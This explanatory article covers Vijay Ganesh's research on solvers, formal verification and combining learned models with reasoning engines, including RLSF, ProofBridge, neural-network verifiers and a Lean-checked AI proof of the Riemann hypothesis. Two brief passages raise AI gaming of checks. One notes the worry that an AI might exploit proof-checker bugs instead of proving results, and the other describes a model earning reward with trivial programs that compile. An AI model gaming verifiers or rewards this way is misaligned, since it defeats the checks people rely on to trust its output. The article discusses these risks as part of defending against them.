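# Vijay Ganesh on what formal methods can and cannot guarantee about AI

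## Who Vijay Ganesh is and what a formal guarantee means

Vijay Ganesh is a professor of computer science at Georgia Tech. He builds solvers, which are programs that decide whether a mathematical formula has a solution. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does it, rely heavily on solvers. Ganesh is among the researchers who want to bring such proofs to machine learning, where the usual evidence that a system behaves well is its performance on tests.

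Ganesh received his PhD from Stanford in 2007 and then spent five years as a research scientist at MIT. From 2012 to 2023 he taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada where, according to his CV, he co-directed the Waterloo Artificial Intelligence Institute from March 2021 to April 2023. He moved to Georgia Tech in September 2023. He proposes that in AI, a learning system should suggest answers and a reasoning engine should check them. The value of that check depends on what a solver can prove, which a very small program is enough to show.

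### A three-line program

The position paper *Machine learning and logic* (Ganesh, Seshia and Jha, online June 2023) describes formal verification as a yes-or-no question with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of the environment it runs in, and the property the system should have. The property is stated precisely in a formal language and is called the specification. This description draws on earlier work by Seshia. The program that does the checking is called the verifier. If it answers no, it usually gives a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. If the answer is yes, some tools also supply a certificate, a written proof that a separate program can check.

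Here is a system:

```
read x
y = x * x
return y - x
```

Can it ever return a negative number? Suppose the environment may supply any whole number as x. To put the question to a solver, one turns each line into an equation, calls the result r, and then adds the *opposite* of the desired property:

y = x · x  and  r = y − x  and  r < 0

The solver searches for values that make all three parts true at once. If it finds some, the value of x is a counterexample. If it proves there are none, no input can produce a negative result. This formula has none, because r equals x(x − 1), and two consecutive whole numbers never have opposite signs.

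That is a formal guarantee, a proof that a stated model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. The proof applies only to the stated model, and real computers do not store arbitrary whole numbers. In Java, an ordinary integer has 32 bits, and a result above 2,147,483,647 wraps around to the negative end of the range. Under that model the same formula has a solution, because the program returns −2,147,432,674 when given 46,342.

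A tester could easily miss this, because every whole number from −46,340 to 46,341 gives a correct result. Somebody could run 92,682 different tests, see no failure, and conclude that the program was fine. With a single 32-bit input, a tester could still run all 4.3 billion cases, but with two there are about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try. The solver does not need to run them, since it reasons about the formula. If the environment only supplies numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, adding that fact to the formula makes the proof succeed again, even on the 32-bit machine.

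The same trade-off exists for neural networks. Bardin, Jha and Ganesh organised a seminar in July 2022 at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In their report on it, *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, they note that testing methods often scale to larger networks than verification does, but give no guarantees.

Proofs about programs that keep running also need induction. For example, suppose a program starts with x = 0 and y = 0, and at each step adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. To prove that x never goes negative, one shows that x is not negative at the start, and that if x is not negative before a step, it is not negative after it. The second part fails, because from x = 0 and y = −1, one step gives x = −1. The program never reaches that state, but assuming only that x is not negative doesn't rule it out. If the claim is strengthened to say that neither x nor y is ever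 negative, both parts can be proved.

Ganesh and his co-authors call such an added condition an auxiliary inductive invariant. They write that when a proof of a correct system fails at the second step, the condition was usually too weak, and the checker is rarely at fault. Proving something therefore often means finding the right extra condition, which takes something closer to a guess, although checking a candidate is mechanical.

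### The solvers Ganesh built

A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. An SMT solver also handles formulas about numbers, text strings, arrays and other data. A 32-bit number is 32 true-or-false variables, so a solver can translate the Java version of the example into pure SAT.

Ganesh's first well-known solver, STP (2005 to 2012), handles this kind of machine arithmetic, along with arrays. It helped make symbolic execution practical. In symbolic execution, a tool follows a program with symbols in place of actual inputs, collects the conditions along one path, and uses the solver to find an input that makes the program take that path. Ganesh writes in *Research Statement* that STP has helped find over a thousand security bugs in Debian Linux tools. A 2006 paper on the method, "Automatically Generating Inputs of Death",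 won a Test of Time Award ten years later. Most of this success was in finding counterexamples. Finding no bugs proves little unless the tool has covered every path, which it generally cannot do on large programs.

The Z3str family of solvers, begun in 2013, handles text, which makes it useful for web security, where an attacker's input is often a string of characters. Its users include Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Google. In 2017 Ganesh proved that one natural combination of equations between strings, string lengths, and conversion between strings and integers is undecidable. Any solver for such problems that gives only correct answers must therefore sometimes stop without an answer or run forever.

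MapleSAT is the solver that connects this work to machine learning. Computer scientists believe that no method solves every SAT problem quickly, yet modern solvers can solve industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. They do this by learning from dead ends. Suppose a formula requires "a or b" and also "a or not b". The solver guesses that a is false. The first requirement then forces b to be true, which violates the second. The solver works out the cause, records that a must be true, and undoes its guess. On a real formula, one recorded fact can rule out an enormous number of combinations that would fail.

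The choice of which variable to guess next greatly affects the solver's speed. MapleSAT treats this choice as a reinforcement learning problem, meaning that the program learns from rewards which actions work best. Variables that recently helped to produce a new fact get a higher score, and the solver tries them sooner. Versions of MapleSAT won two gold medals at the 2016 SAT competition and two silvers in 2017. Bad guesses by the learned part can slow the solver down, but they cannot make its answer wrong, because every fact it records follows logically from the formula.

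MathCheck combines a SAT solver with a computer algebra system, a program that contains a lot of mathematical knowledge but is poor at searching. Ganesh and his students used it to find the smallest counterexample to the Williamson conjecture, a question in combinatorics open since 1944. Proving that a counterexample is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller case, which no amount of sampling would do.

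### Soundness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts something that violates the specification. This demanding standard is why Ganesh does not simply replace solvers with neural networks.

NeuroSAT is a neural network that takes in a formula as a graph and predicts whether it has a solution. Because such predictors are sometimes wrong, Ganesh and colleagues class them as "inherently incomplete or unsound" and say they need some correction mechanism. If a predictor wrongly reported that the 32-bit formula for the three-line program has no solution, anyone relying on it would certify a program that fails at 46,342. Being right on 99% of formulas does not help much, because nobody knows in advance which ones the predictor will get wrong.

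Conventional solvers can have bugs too. The position paper calls the leading SAT solvers "a jumble of complex and intricate heuristics". Certificates help because nobody has to trust the large program that found a proof if a small, separate program can check it.

### Reasoning and learning

Ganesh describes AI as having two halves that developed separately: learning, which draws general patterns from examples, and reasoning, which derives consequences by the rules of logic. His case for joining them has changed over the years, and making AI safe was not his original reason.

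In the abstract for his October 2018 talk, the University of Waterloo's *Inaugural Seminar • AI Institute*, Ganesh wrote of combining "two major paradigms of AI" to design efficient SAT solvers. He used learning to improve reasoning, but not the reverse. In his undated research statement, he describes his life's interest as the automation of mathematics "in the spirit of Leibniz and Hilbert".

By the Dagstuhl seminar of July 2022, the other direction was getting equal attention. Bardin and colleagues write that neural networks were already going into cars, defence infrastructure and government decision-making, and they call these networks "brittle, unreliable" and a significant security and privacy problem. They wanted to use solvers to analyse the networks and logical constraints to guide their training. The position paper of June 2023 covers both how learning can make reasoning engines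 more efficient and how reasoning can make learned systems more accurate and trustworthy.

The abstract for Georgia Tech's *Vijay Ganesh Seminar* (2025), which the university posted that April, emphasizes large language models. In it, Ganesh says that trustworthy AI, AI for science and AI for mathematics require both a learning system and a reasoning engine. He calls the learning system a synthesizer, because it generates code, proofs, equations or even molecules, and the reasoning engine a verifier. An abstract for a talk at the University of Göttingen has nearly the same wording, so this is probably his standard description.

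The argument for combining learned models with solvers is that each supplies what the other lacks. A learned model produces plausible candidates from messy data but cannot guarantee that they are correct. A solver can provide that guarantee, but it has to search a huge space and depends on good guesses about which variable to try or which extra condition would complete a proof. Ganesh and colleagues saw the learned model's weakness in the language models of 2023, crediting them with "spectacular feats" but noting that they also "fail spectacularly" on many problems of logic and mathematics.

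The evidence that learning can improve solvers was good, since MapleSAT won medals against other solvers on shared problems. The evidence that solvers can improve learning was much thinner in 2023. The position paper presents no new experiments. The systems it reviews solved sudoku puzzles from images, planned routes on pictures of maps, and fitted equations to data with a solver checking the results against known facts. On the verification of neural networks, its authors thought it "too early to tell" which approaches would win. They also write that some new problems "seem solvable only via combinations of learning and reasoning", but their examples support only the weaker claim that the combination helps.

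### What he has said in public

Most of Ganesh's public record consists of technical papers, co-authored position papers, and abstracts for talks. His CV lists 90 invited talks from September 2007 to November 2024, all with technical titles. In *Award-winning Software Tool Uses Innovative Approach* (2024), a Georgia Tech news story about a prize-winning solver he built with his student John Lu, he compares SMT solvers to "a Swiss Army Knife" for software engineering and trustworthy AI, and says he is using automated reasoning "to analyze, test, and improve ML models". Georgia Tech's profile of him when he arrived in 2023, *New Professor Explores Logical Reasoning in AI*, is about automated reasoning as a field. While he was co-director at Waterloo, he was a guest on the institute's podcast, *Let's Talk AI*, which includes a short biography with his episode.

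Ganesh has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk from AI or how governments should regulate AI. He may have touched on either in the podcast or in a lecture, but neither is a theme of his written work. He comes closest in the Dagstuhl report, where he and his co-organisers call the reliability, safety and security of neural networks "a critical challenge for society at large". They then describe the specific problem of adversarial inputs, where small changes to an input make a network give a wrong answer, which is very different from an AI system escaping human control.

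He has some connection to policy. He lists "helping shape governmental policy on AI" among the duties of the Waterloo co-directorship, but doesn't name a policy or a position. He has been a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo since October 2022, though the biography on the school's *Vijay Ganesh* page is about SAT and SMT solvers.

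## Using a reasoning engine to check what a model produces

Suppose someone asks a language model for the three-line program and requires that it never return a negative number, whatever 32-bit number it reads. The model is what Ganesh calls the synthesizer. It proposes a version that does all its arithmetic in 32 bits. The verifier, here an SMT solver, turns the program into a formula and finds that the requirement fails at 46,342. The model receives that number as a correction and proposes a new version that calculates in 64 bits. The solver searches again for an input that gives a negative result, proves that there is none, and accepts the program. (It would also accept a program that always returns 0, because the specification only rules out negative results.)

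Ganesh and colleagues call this pattern a corrective feedback loop. They point out that SAT solvers already contain one, because a solver records a new fact after each dead end. In *RLSF*, Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024) name the guessing method behind MapleSAT as one inspiration for their method of training language models.

The comparison is imperfect. A SAT solver cannot run into the same dead end again as long as it keeps the fact it recorded, but a language model may repeat a mistake even after training on a correction, which slightly changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

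### Training on corrections or checking each answer

In his Georgia Tech abstract, Ganesh writes that the verifier's feedback can reach a model during training, fine-tuning or inference. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, and inference is when the model answers a question.

During training and fine-tuning, the corrections change the model's weights, which usually makes errors rarer. But the verifier no longer runs when a user asks something, so nobody has proved anything about the answer. A verifier used at inference can check each answer before the user sees it. If the verifier is sound, every answer that passes meets its specification, however bad the model is.

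The table uses invented numbers to show the difference. A model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 97% after training on feedback. An answer is "wrong" if it violates the specification, and the sound verifier is assumed to accept every correct answer.

| Set-up (all numbers illustrative) | Wrong answers delivered | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90% model, no checking | 100 | 0 |
| 97% model, no checking | 30 | 0 |
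| 97% model, with tests that catch 80% of wrong answers | 6 | 24 |
| 97% model, with a sound verifier | 0 | 30 |
| 90% model, with a sound verifier | 0 | 100 |

When a sound verifier checks every answer, no wrong answers reach the user however the model was trained, but training still affects how often the user gets no answer. Real verifiers also run out of time on some correct answers. If that happened to a tenth of the 970 correct ones, refusals would rise from 30 to 127, and the user would still receive no wrong answers. Sending the counterexample back to the model for another try would turn some refusals into answers.

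The verifier certifies each of the 970 accepted answers individually, but it doesn't certify the model. Without the verifier, the model's next answer would still have a 3% chance of being wrong.

### RLSF: solver feedback during fine-tuning

Developers commonly fine-tune language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. Jha and colleagues object that this second network is an unsound black box, and that a single score for a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Their alternative, reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (RLSF), presented at the ECAI conference in 2025, takes the reward from a reasoning tool.

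In each round, the model writes an answer in a formal language such as C++, and the tool analyses it and reports where the errors are. A reward function turns that report into one number for each token (a word or piece of a word). A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that tokens with high rewards become more likely. The method works with an ordinary compiler or solver because training doesn't need to compute a gradient through the tool. Jha and colleagues call the tool's report a certificate, a term they use loosely to cover both compiler error messages and proofs.

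They tried this on five tasks. In the coding task, the model had to turn line-by-line English pseudo-code into C++. They trained it on 14,548 examples from 519 contest problems and tested it on 1,778 examples from 158 other problems. Tokens on a line with a compiler error scored 0. All other tokens scored 1 plus the share of test cases the program passed, and that share was zero if the program did not compile.

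For the three chemistry tasks, the model wrote molecules as strings of symbols. A chemistry program, RDKit, flagged malformed strings and atoms with an impossible number of bonds. Other rules penalised errors such as a predicted reaction product with atoms that were not in the starting materials. The last task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 4, 6 and 7, one solution is (7 − 4 + 1) × 6. A computer algebra system supplied the feedback.

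| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | Before tool feedback | After yes-or-no feedback | After RLSF | Larger model, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-code to C++, passes all tests | CodeGemma 2B | 9.00% | 12.77% | 28.80% | GPT-3.5: 20.98% |
| Molecule from a description, exact match | Galactica 1.3B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.5% | GPT-4: 3.0% |
| Product of a reaction, exact match | Galactica 1.3B | 8.0% | 11.7% | 19.8% | GPT-4: 0.4% |
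| Starting materials for a product, exact match | Galactica 1.3B | 22.3% | 26.1% | 34.5% | GPT-4: 0.8% |
| Game of 24, solved | Llama 2 7B | 1% | 1% | 26% | GPT-4: 69% |

In the first four rows, "before" refers to the model once it has had ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples. In the Game of 24, it refers to the original model with a prompting method that explores several partial solutions.

The useful comparison is between versions of the same model, and the version trained with RLSF did best on every task with every model that Jha and colleagues tried. The comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much less useful, because nobody had fine-tuned those models for the tasks and both are now long out of date. The claim that the coding models beat GPT-3.5 is also too broad, since only CodeGemma did so on every measure. A StableCode model with 2.7 billion parameters passed 18.44% of test cases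 on average, compared with 24.29% for GPT-3.5.

It is also hard to tell how much of the coding gain came from the finer-grained reward, because the RLSF reward included test results while the yes-or-no reward only reflected whether the program compiled. A model that learns from test results ought to pass more tests even without finer-grained feedback. The Game of 24 is better evidence for the finer feedback, since both rewards came from the same algebra system and only the token-level version helped.

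How much the tool establishes varies by task. A compiler can settle whether a program is well-formed C++, but the tests are only evidence that it does the right thing. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote: whether a C++ program is equivalent to its pseudo-code is undecidable in general, so by "functionally correct" they mean that it passes the tests. In chemistry, the tool can confirm that a string describes a possible molecule, but not that the reaction would produce it. Galactica's predicted products were valid 99.8% of the time after RLSF, yet matched the recorded product only 19.8% of the time. (Some of the mismatches may be legitimate, because the test used inputs with more than one possible answer.)

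In the Game of 24, a program can always check whether an answer is correct, because the equation only has to use each number once and make 24. Even so, the fine-tuned Llama failed 74 of the 100 test games, and 71% of CodeGemma's programs failed to compile or failed at least one test. Running the algebra system on each final equation would take almost no compute and would replace every wrong equation with a refusal. Jha and colleagues leave both feedback at inference and theoretical guarantees to future work.

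### CoTran and the solver layer

RLSF grew out of *CoTran* (Jana, Jha and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system for translating whole programs between Java and Python. *CoTran* rewarded the model according to how far the compiler got before the first error. A translation that compiled earned a reward of 2. One with 99 tokens and its first error at token 60 earned 60/100, or 0.6.

A model could earn this reward by outputting a trivial program that always compiles, so Jana and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for programs of the wrong length. A program that compiled but was half as long as the reference translation earned about 0.27. CodeBERT, an older model in their comparison, illustrates the risk of rewarding compilation alone. Its Java compiled 96.79% of the time but did the same thing as the Python original only 0.74% of the time.

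The other part of the reward came from symbolic execution. A tool analysed the Java program and generated tests to cover its different paths. One model translated the program into Python, another translated it back, and the tests ran on the result. When translating from Python to Java, the finished system produced translations that passed all the human-written tests 48.68% of the time, compared with 33.79% for CodeT5-base, the model it was built on. Feedback accounts for only part of that gain, since a version with a better way of splitting code into tokens and no feedback reached 40.41%. Passing the solver's tests is only evidence of equivalence. As Jana and colleagues note, testing can show that two programs differ but cannot guarantee that they are equivalent.

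*Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a preprint Ganesh co-authored, puts an SMT solver inside a neural network. The solver layer takes symbols from the network below it and applies a fixed set of rules to them. In visual sudoku, the network reads pictures of digits and the solver fills in the board. When the result is wrong during training, the solver identifies which of its input symbols conflict with the right answer, and the network adjusts those.

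With the full training set, this system completed 79.1% of the boards correctly, while a conventional network completed none. In a test of adding two pictured digits, both systems trained only on pairs of the same digit. The solver version scored 98.1% on all pairs, and the conventional network scored 10.0%. The solver gave no advantage on one version of a task with pictured equations, where the network saw the whole equation at once and both systems scored 25.4%.

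In Georgia Tech's project list *AI for Software Engineering*, Ganesh's group writes that the layer lets networks enforce logical constraints. That is true, but the guarantee it gives about each output is narrow. Fredrikson and colleagues describe the output as "valid, although not necessarily correct". If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the solver can return a legal sudoku board that solves a different puzzle from the one it was given. The preprint also proves that, under strict conditions, training converges close to the best available network, but the models in the experiments used a different training algorithm, to which the proof does not necessarily apply.

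### Lean proofs and repair at inference

The group's more recent work uses Lean as a verifier when the model answers. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are too many steps to check by hand. In Lean, a small program called the kernel makes the final check.

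*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a paper for ICLR 2026, translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. The system looks up five related Lean proofs as examples, and a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters writes a translation. If Lean rejects it, the model gets the error message and its location and tries again. A second language model judges whether the Lean theorem has the same meaning as the English one, and its feedback also goes back to the first model. The system allows up to five repairs.

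With 32 attempts per problem, Lean accepted at least one translation for 95.49% of 244 competition and undergraduate problems, compared with 89.75% without the repair loop. An accepted translation is a full proof of the Lean theorem, but that theorem may differ from the one in the English text. Only 62.70% of the problems had a translation whose theorem was proved equivalent to the reference version, up from 55.33% without repairs. That figure may be somewhat low, because a translation counted only if another AI model found a proof of the equivalence.

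So the loop contains two verifiers of very different quality. Lean's kernel is meant to be sound, while the language model that compares meanings may get the comparison wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest case so far of certifying an AI's output without trusting the AI came from outside Ganesh's group. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper to read. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

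The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), faster than anyone could have refereed it by hand. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. A huge body of code could prove a different theorem under the same name, so two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge's code proved with the one in Mathlib and found that they were the same. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that contained no executable code, so that nothing malicious in the original could interfere.

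Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, looked for hidden assumptions, because a Lean file can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Rubinstein found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems relied on and found no errors.

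All this assumes that the checkers are sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen one try without explicit instructions, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That formal proof assumes set theory, which is a minimal assumption by mathematicians' standards. Con-leche was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

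People could be certain the proof was correct well before they understood it. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, which still left thirteen intermediate claims unproved. Three days later, a team at Anthropic and Claude released a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check.

None of these checks certified Claude. The results would have been the same if a student had written the file, and Claude's next proof will need checking too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows what can happen without such checks. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November, three papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. Many of the papers with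 Lean code had not yet undergone the kind of systematic tests that the Riemann proof later passed.

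## Two limits: writing the specification and scaling the proof

Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for the Riemann proof, an advantage that most uses of AI lack. Someone who wants a guarantee about a new program, or about an equation fitted to laboratory data, usually has to write the specification first. If the specification leaves something out, a solver can prove that a wrong answer meets it.

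### True rules and a wrong formula

Scott, Panju and Ganesh (2020), in *LGML*, describe logic-guided machine learning, a way of finding a formula from data. The user supplies the data and a few known facts about the formula. A learning algorithm fits a formula to the data, and an SMT solver searches for an input where that formula violates one of the facts. If it finds one, the system gets the correct output for that input from an outside source, such as a measurement, adds it to the data, and learns again. The system stops when the solver proves that no violations remain.

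Scott and colleagues compare this to program verification, with the known facts as a "(partial) specification". One of their examples is the formula for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs a and b. Someone who doesn't know the Pythagorean theorem may still know that the hypotenuse is shorter than a + b and that swapping a and b does not change its length.

The guesses below are invented. The true hypotenuse for legs 3 and 4 is 5.

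| Guess | Result for 3 and 4 | Same if the legs swap | Less than a + b | Greater than each leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| max(a, b) + min(a, b)/2 | 5.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| √(a² + b²) | 5 | yes | yes | yes |

max(a, b) satisfies the first two rules. Adding the rule that the hypotenuse is longer than each leg excludes it, but the second guess satisfies all three rules for every pair of positive lengths, and a solver could prove that it does. Adding another true rule, that doubling both legs doubles the hypotenuse, doesn't exclude the second guess either, since it gives 11 for legs of 6 and 8. The rule f(a, b)² = a² + b² would exclude every wrong guess, but that is the theorem the system was supposed to find.

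In logic-guided machine learning the formula must also fit the data closely, so a single measured triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 would rule out the second guess. But the measurements are limited, so a formula can match all of them, obey every rule, and still be wrong for inputs that weren't measured.

Scott and colleagues also tried to learn the sine function, using the fact that sin² x + cos² x = 1. Because cosine is the derivative of sine, they could require that the square of the learned function plus the square of its derivative equal 1. The constant function 1 also meets this condition, so the system still needed data to learn sine. With 32 training points, it reached a typical error of 0.037, lower than a conventional network's error with 100,000. The condition was clearly very useful for learning, even though it falls far short of defining sine.

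The solver's check has a small tolerance for numerical error, which slightly changes what it proves. The hypotenuse must be less than a + b, so a guess of exactly a + b breaks the rule. That guess still passes the check, because the solver reports a violation only when the result exceeds a + b by more than the tolerance.

Ashok, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Guided Genetic Algorithms*, applied the idea to 16 physics equations. Their simple learning algorithm first produced r₁ + r₂ for two resistors in parallel. This formula breaks the rule that the combined resistance is zero if either resistance is zero. Once the scoring included that rule, the algorithm found the correct formula, r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Eureqa, a commercial tool, needed about 8 data points for this equation with the method and 21 without it.

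This later system gives no proof. Ashok and colleagues explain that checking a formula against such rules can be extremely slow or undecidable, so their tool only evaluates the formula at boundary values and the data points.

### Who checks the rules?

Ashok and colleagues state that they assume users know the correct rules, but one rule in their own list is false as written. The rule is that the distance between the points (x₀, y₀) and (x₁, y₁) equals y₁ if the other three coordinates are zero. If y₁ is −3, the distance is 3. The mistake does no harm if every coordinate in the data is positive, but it is easy to make and to overlook.

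A solver can detect when two rules contradict each other or a rule conflicts with the data, but it has only formulas, so it cannot determine what the author meant. Someone has to read the specification and test it on cases where they know the answer.

Proof checkers don't solve this either, because a hallucinated specification can have a valid proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, since the checker will reject anything invalid. That is right about the proof, but the checker doesn't test whether the specification is correct, which is why ProofBridge needed a second check on whether each Lean theorem had the intended meaning.

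In their 2023 position paper, Ganesh and colleagues say that the usual loop of candidates and counterexamples "falls short" when checking is expensive, when the counterexamples are unhelpful, or when "high-quality formal specifications are unavailable". One alternative they mention is to look for distinguishing inputs, where the system takes two candidates that both seem correct and finds an input on which they disagree. For the triangle, it might return legs of 3 and 4, where the candidates give 5 and 5.5, and a person with a ruler could decide between them. Answering a concrete question like this is often easier than writing a complete specification. The method still needs someone who knows the answer, and it can only choose among the candidates it has.

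For learned systems, Ganesh and colleagues write about improving robustness "with respect to partial specifications or domain knowledge". That modest wording seems right, because no one knows how to write a formula that is true of all and only the images that show a stop sign, which is why people train networks to recognise them.

### Local robustness

What researchers usually try to prove about an image classifier is therefore something much weaker, called local robustness. Take an image x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

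for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,  label(x′) = label(x)

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the label must stay the same even if every pixel gets up to 2 steps lighter or darker at once.

The formula does not define a stop sign, so a network can satisfy it and still mislabel images. A network that labels every image a stop sign is robust everywhere, and one that mistakes a particular stop sign for a green light may also be robust there if it gives all nearby images the same wrong label. The proof also covers only images close to x, so a photograph outside that range needs a new proof.

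Even against deliberate attacks, the property is an incomplete defence. *Goose* (Scott, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with an attack in which researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign and a network mistook it for a different signal. Tape changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a proof that allows only a tiny change to each pixel does not cover this attack.

### Why networks are hard to verify

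Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. For any given on-off pattern, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid trying every pattern by first computing the range of each z when the input stays within ε of x. If z can only be between 1 and 4, the unit is always on. If such bounds settle 270 of the 300 units, the remaining 30 have about a billion patterns, which is manageable. A larger ε leaves more units undecided. Rough bounds are quick to compute and sometimes enough to prove robustness, but when they aren't, the network may still be robust. A method that always reaches an answer has to search the remaining patterns in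 some way, and because the problem is NP-complete, probably no method is fast on every network.

Goose, a tool from Ganesh's group, tries to make better use of existing verifiers. It breaks a question into subproblems, and a neural network predicts which is most likely to contain a counterexample and how long each of 14 solving methods would take. Goose starts with short time limits and raises them if every method fails. In the 2022 paper, it scored 47.3% better than the previous year's competition winner on more than 800 problems. The score adds up running times and counts a failure as twice the time limit. Scott (2024), in *Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning*, a thesis Ganesh supervised, reports smaller gains from a later evaluation, 37.7% on the 2021 competition problems and 25.6% on the 2022 problems.

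The predictor in Goose has eight layers of 1,024 units, and nobody needs to verify it. As in MapleSAT, a bad prediction only wastes time, because the answer comes from the underlying verifier.

Those verifiers may also have weaknesses, and the group built Pierce to find them. Pierce generates and alters networks and specifications, and learns which changes slow a chosen verifier more than others. Scott used it on four leading verifiers, with deliberately small networks of 100 to 400 units, and found cases for each verifier that it handled very badly. On the 25 problems Pierce found for one verifier, Marabou, its total score was 10,899 seconds, while the slowest of the other three scored 816.

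Pierce can also look for wrong answers. A network that violates a specification for some allowed input still violates it when the range of allowed inputs is widened, so a verifier that then reports the network as safe has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) similarly uses test problems with deliberately planted counterexamples. A more recent conference paper, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, uses networks whose robustness is known from their construction, and reports several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in popular verifiers. A "verified" label from these verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that has passed Lean's kernel.

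Verification has no single size limit, because so much depends on ε and on how many units the bounds settle. Scott wrote in 2024 that the tools "do not scale to the likes of LLMs". *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) reported that many existing test problems had become trivial, while the harder ones often remained unsolvable. Even if a verifier could handle a large language model, local robustness would be a poor specification for it, because changing a single word in a question may rightly change the answer.

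### Why solvers often succeed anyway

SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers handle huge industrial formulas. Ganesh has studied why for years, and in 2020 he and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi published a book chapter on the question, "On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers".

In his CV, Ganesh attributes this success to the structure of real formulas. One feature is hierarchical community structure, in which variables form clusters that contain smaller clusters, and most requirements link variables in the same cluster. If 300 variables fell into 30 unconnected groups of 10, a solver could handle each group separately and would need to try at most 30 × 2¹⁰, or 30,720, combinations instead of 2³⁰⁰. Real clusters are connected, so the saving is smaller.

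The other part is mergeability, which is how much the facts a solver combines have in common. From "a or b or c" and "not a or b or c", the solver can derive "b or c", which is shorter than either. If the second fact is "not a or d or e" instead, the result is "b or c or d or e", which is longer and less useful.

Ganesh reports that when these measures have values typical of industrial formulas, proof length grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, and the search stays in small regions of it. The evidence is mostly experimental, and he describes a theorem guaranteeing fast running times for such formulas as a goal he has not achieved. His account may also help explain why neural networks are difficult, though this is only an inference. In a fully connected layer, every unit depends on every unit in the layer before, which leaves few separate clusters.

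Some classes of problems have no general method of solution, even if the typical case is well structured. Ganesh proved in 2017 that one such class of string problems is undecidable. One problem in this class is to find a string x of length 3 such that x followed by "1" is the same as "1" followed by x, and x read as a number is below 200. The answer is "111". Many individual formulas in the class are easy, but faster computers or better guesses will not produce a method that solves them all.

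By contrast, Ganesh and his collaborators showed in 2020 that a language limited to simple text patterns, joining strings, and arithmetic on string lengths is decidable, though checking formulas in it can still be very slow. A richer specification language can express more of what people want, but checking formulas in it may be impossible in general.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about the difficulty of SAT, with a proof that a computer checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis said that the worst-case running time for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each requirement involves at most three variables, must be exponential, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of variables n. A stronger version of the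 hypothesis is also false, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many results that other problems are hard assumed one of these hypotheses and have lost that support.

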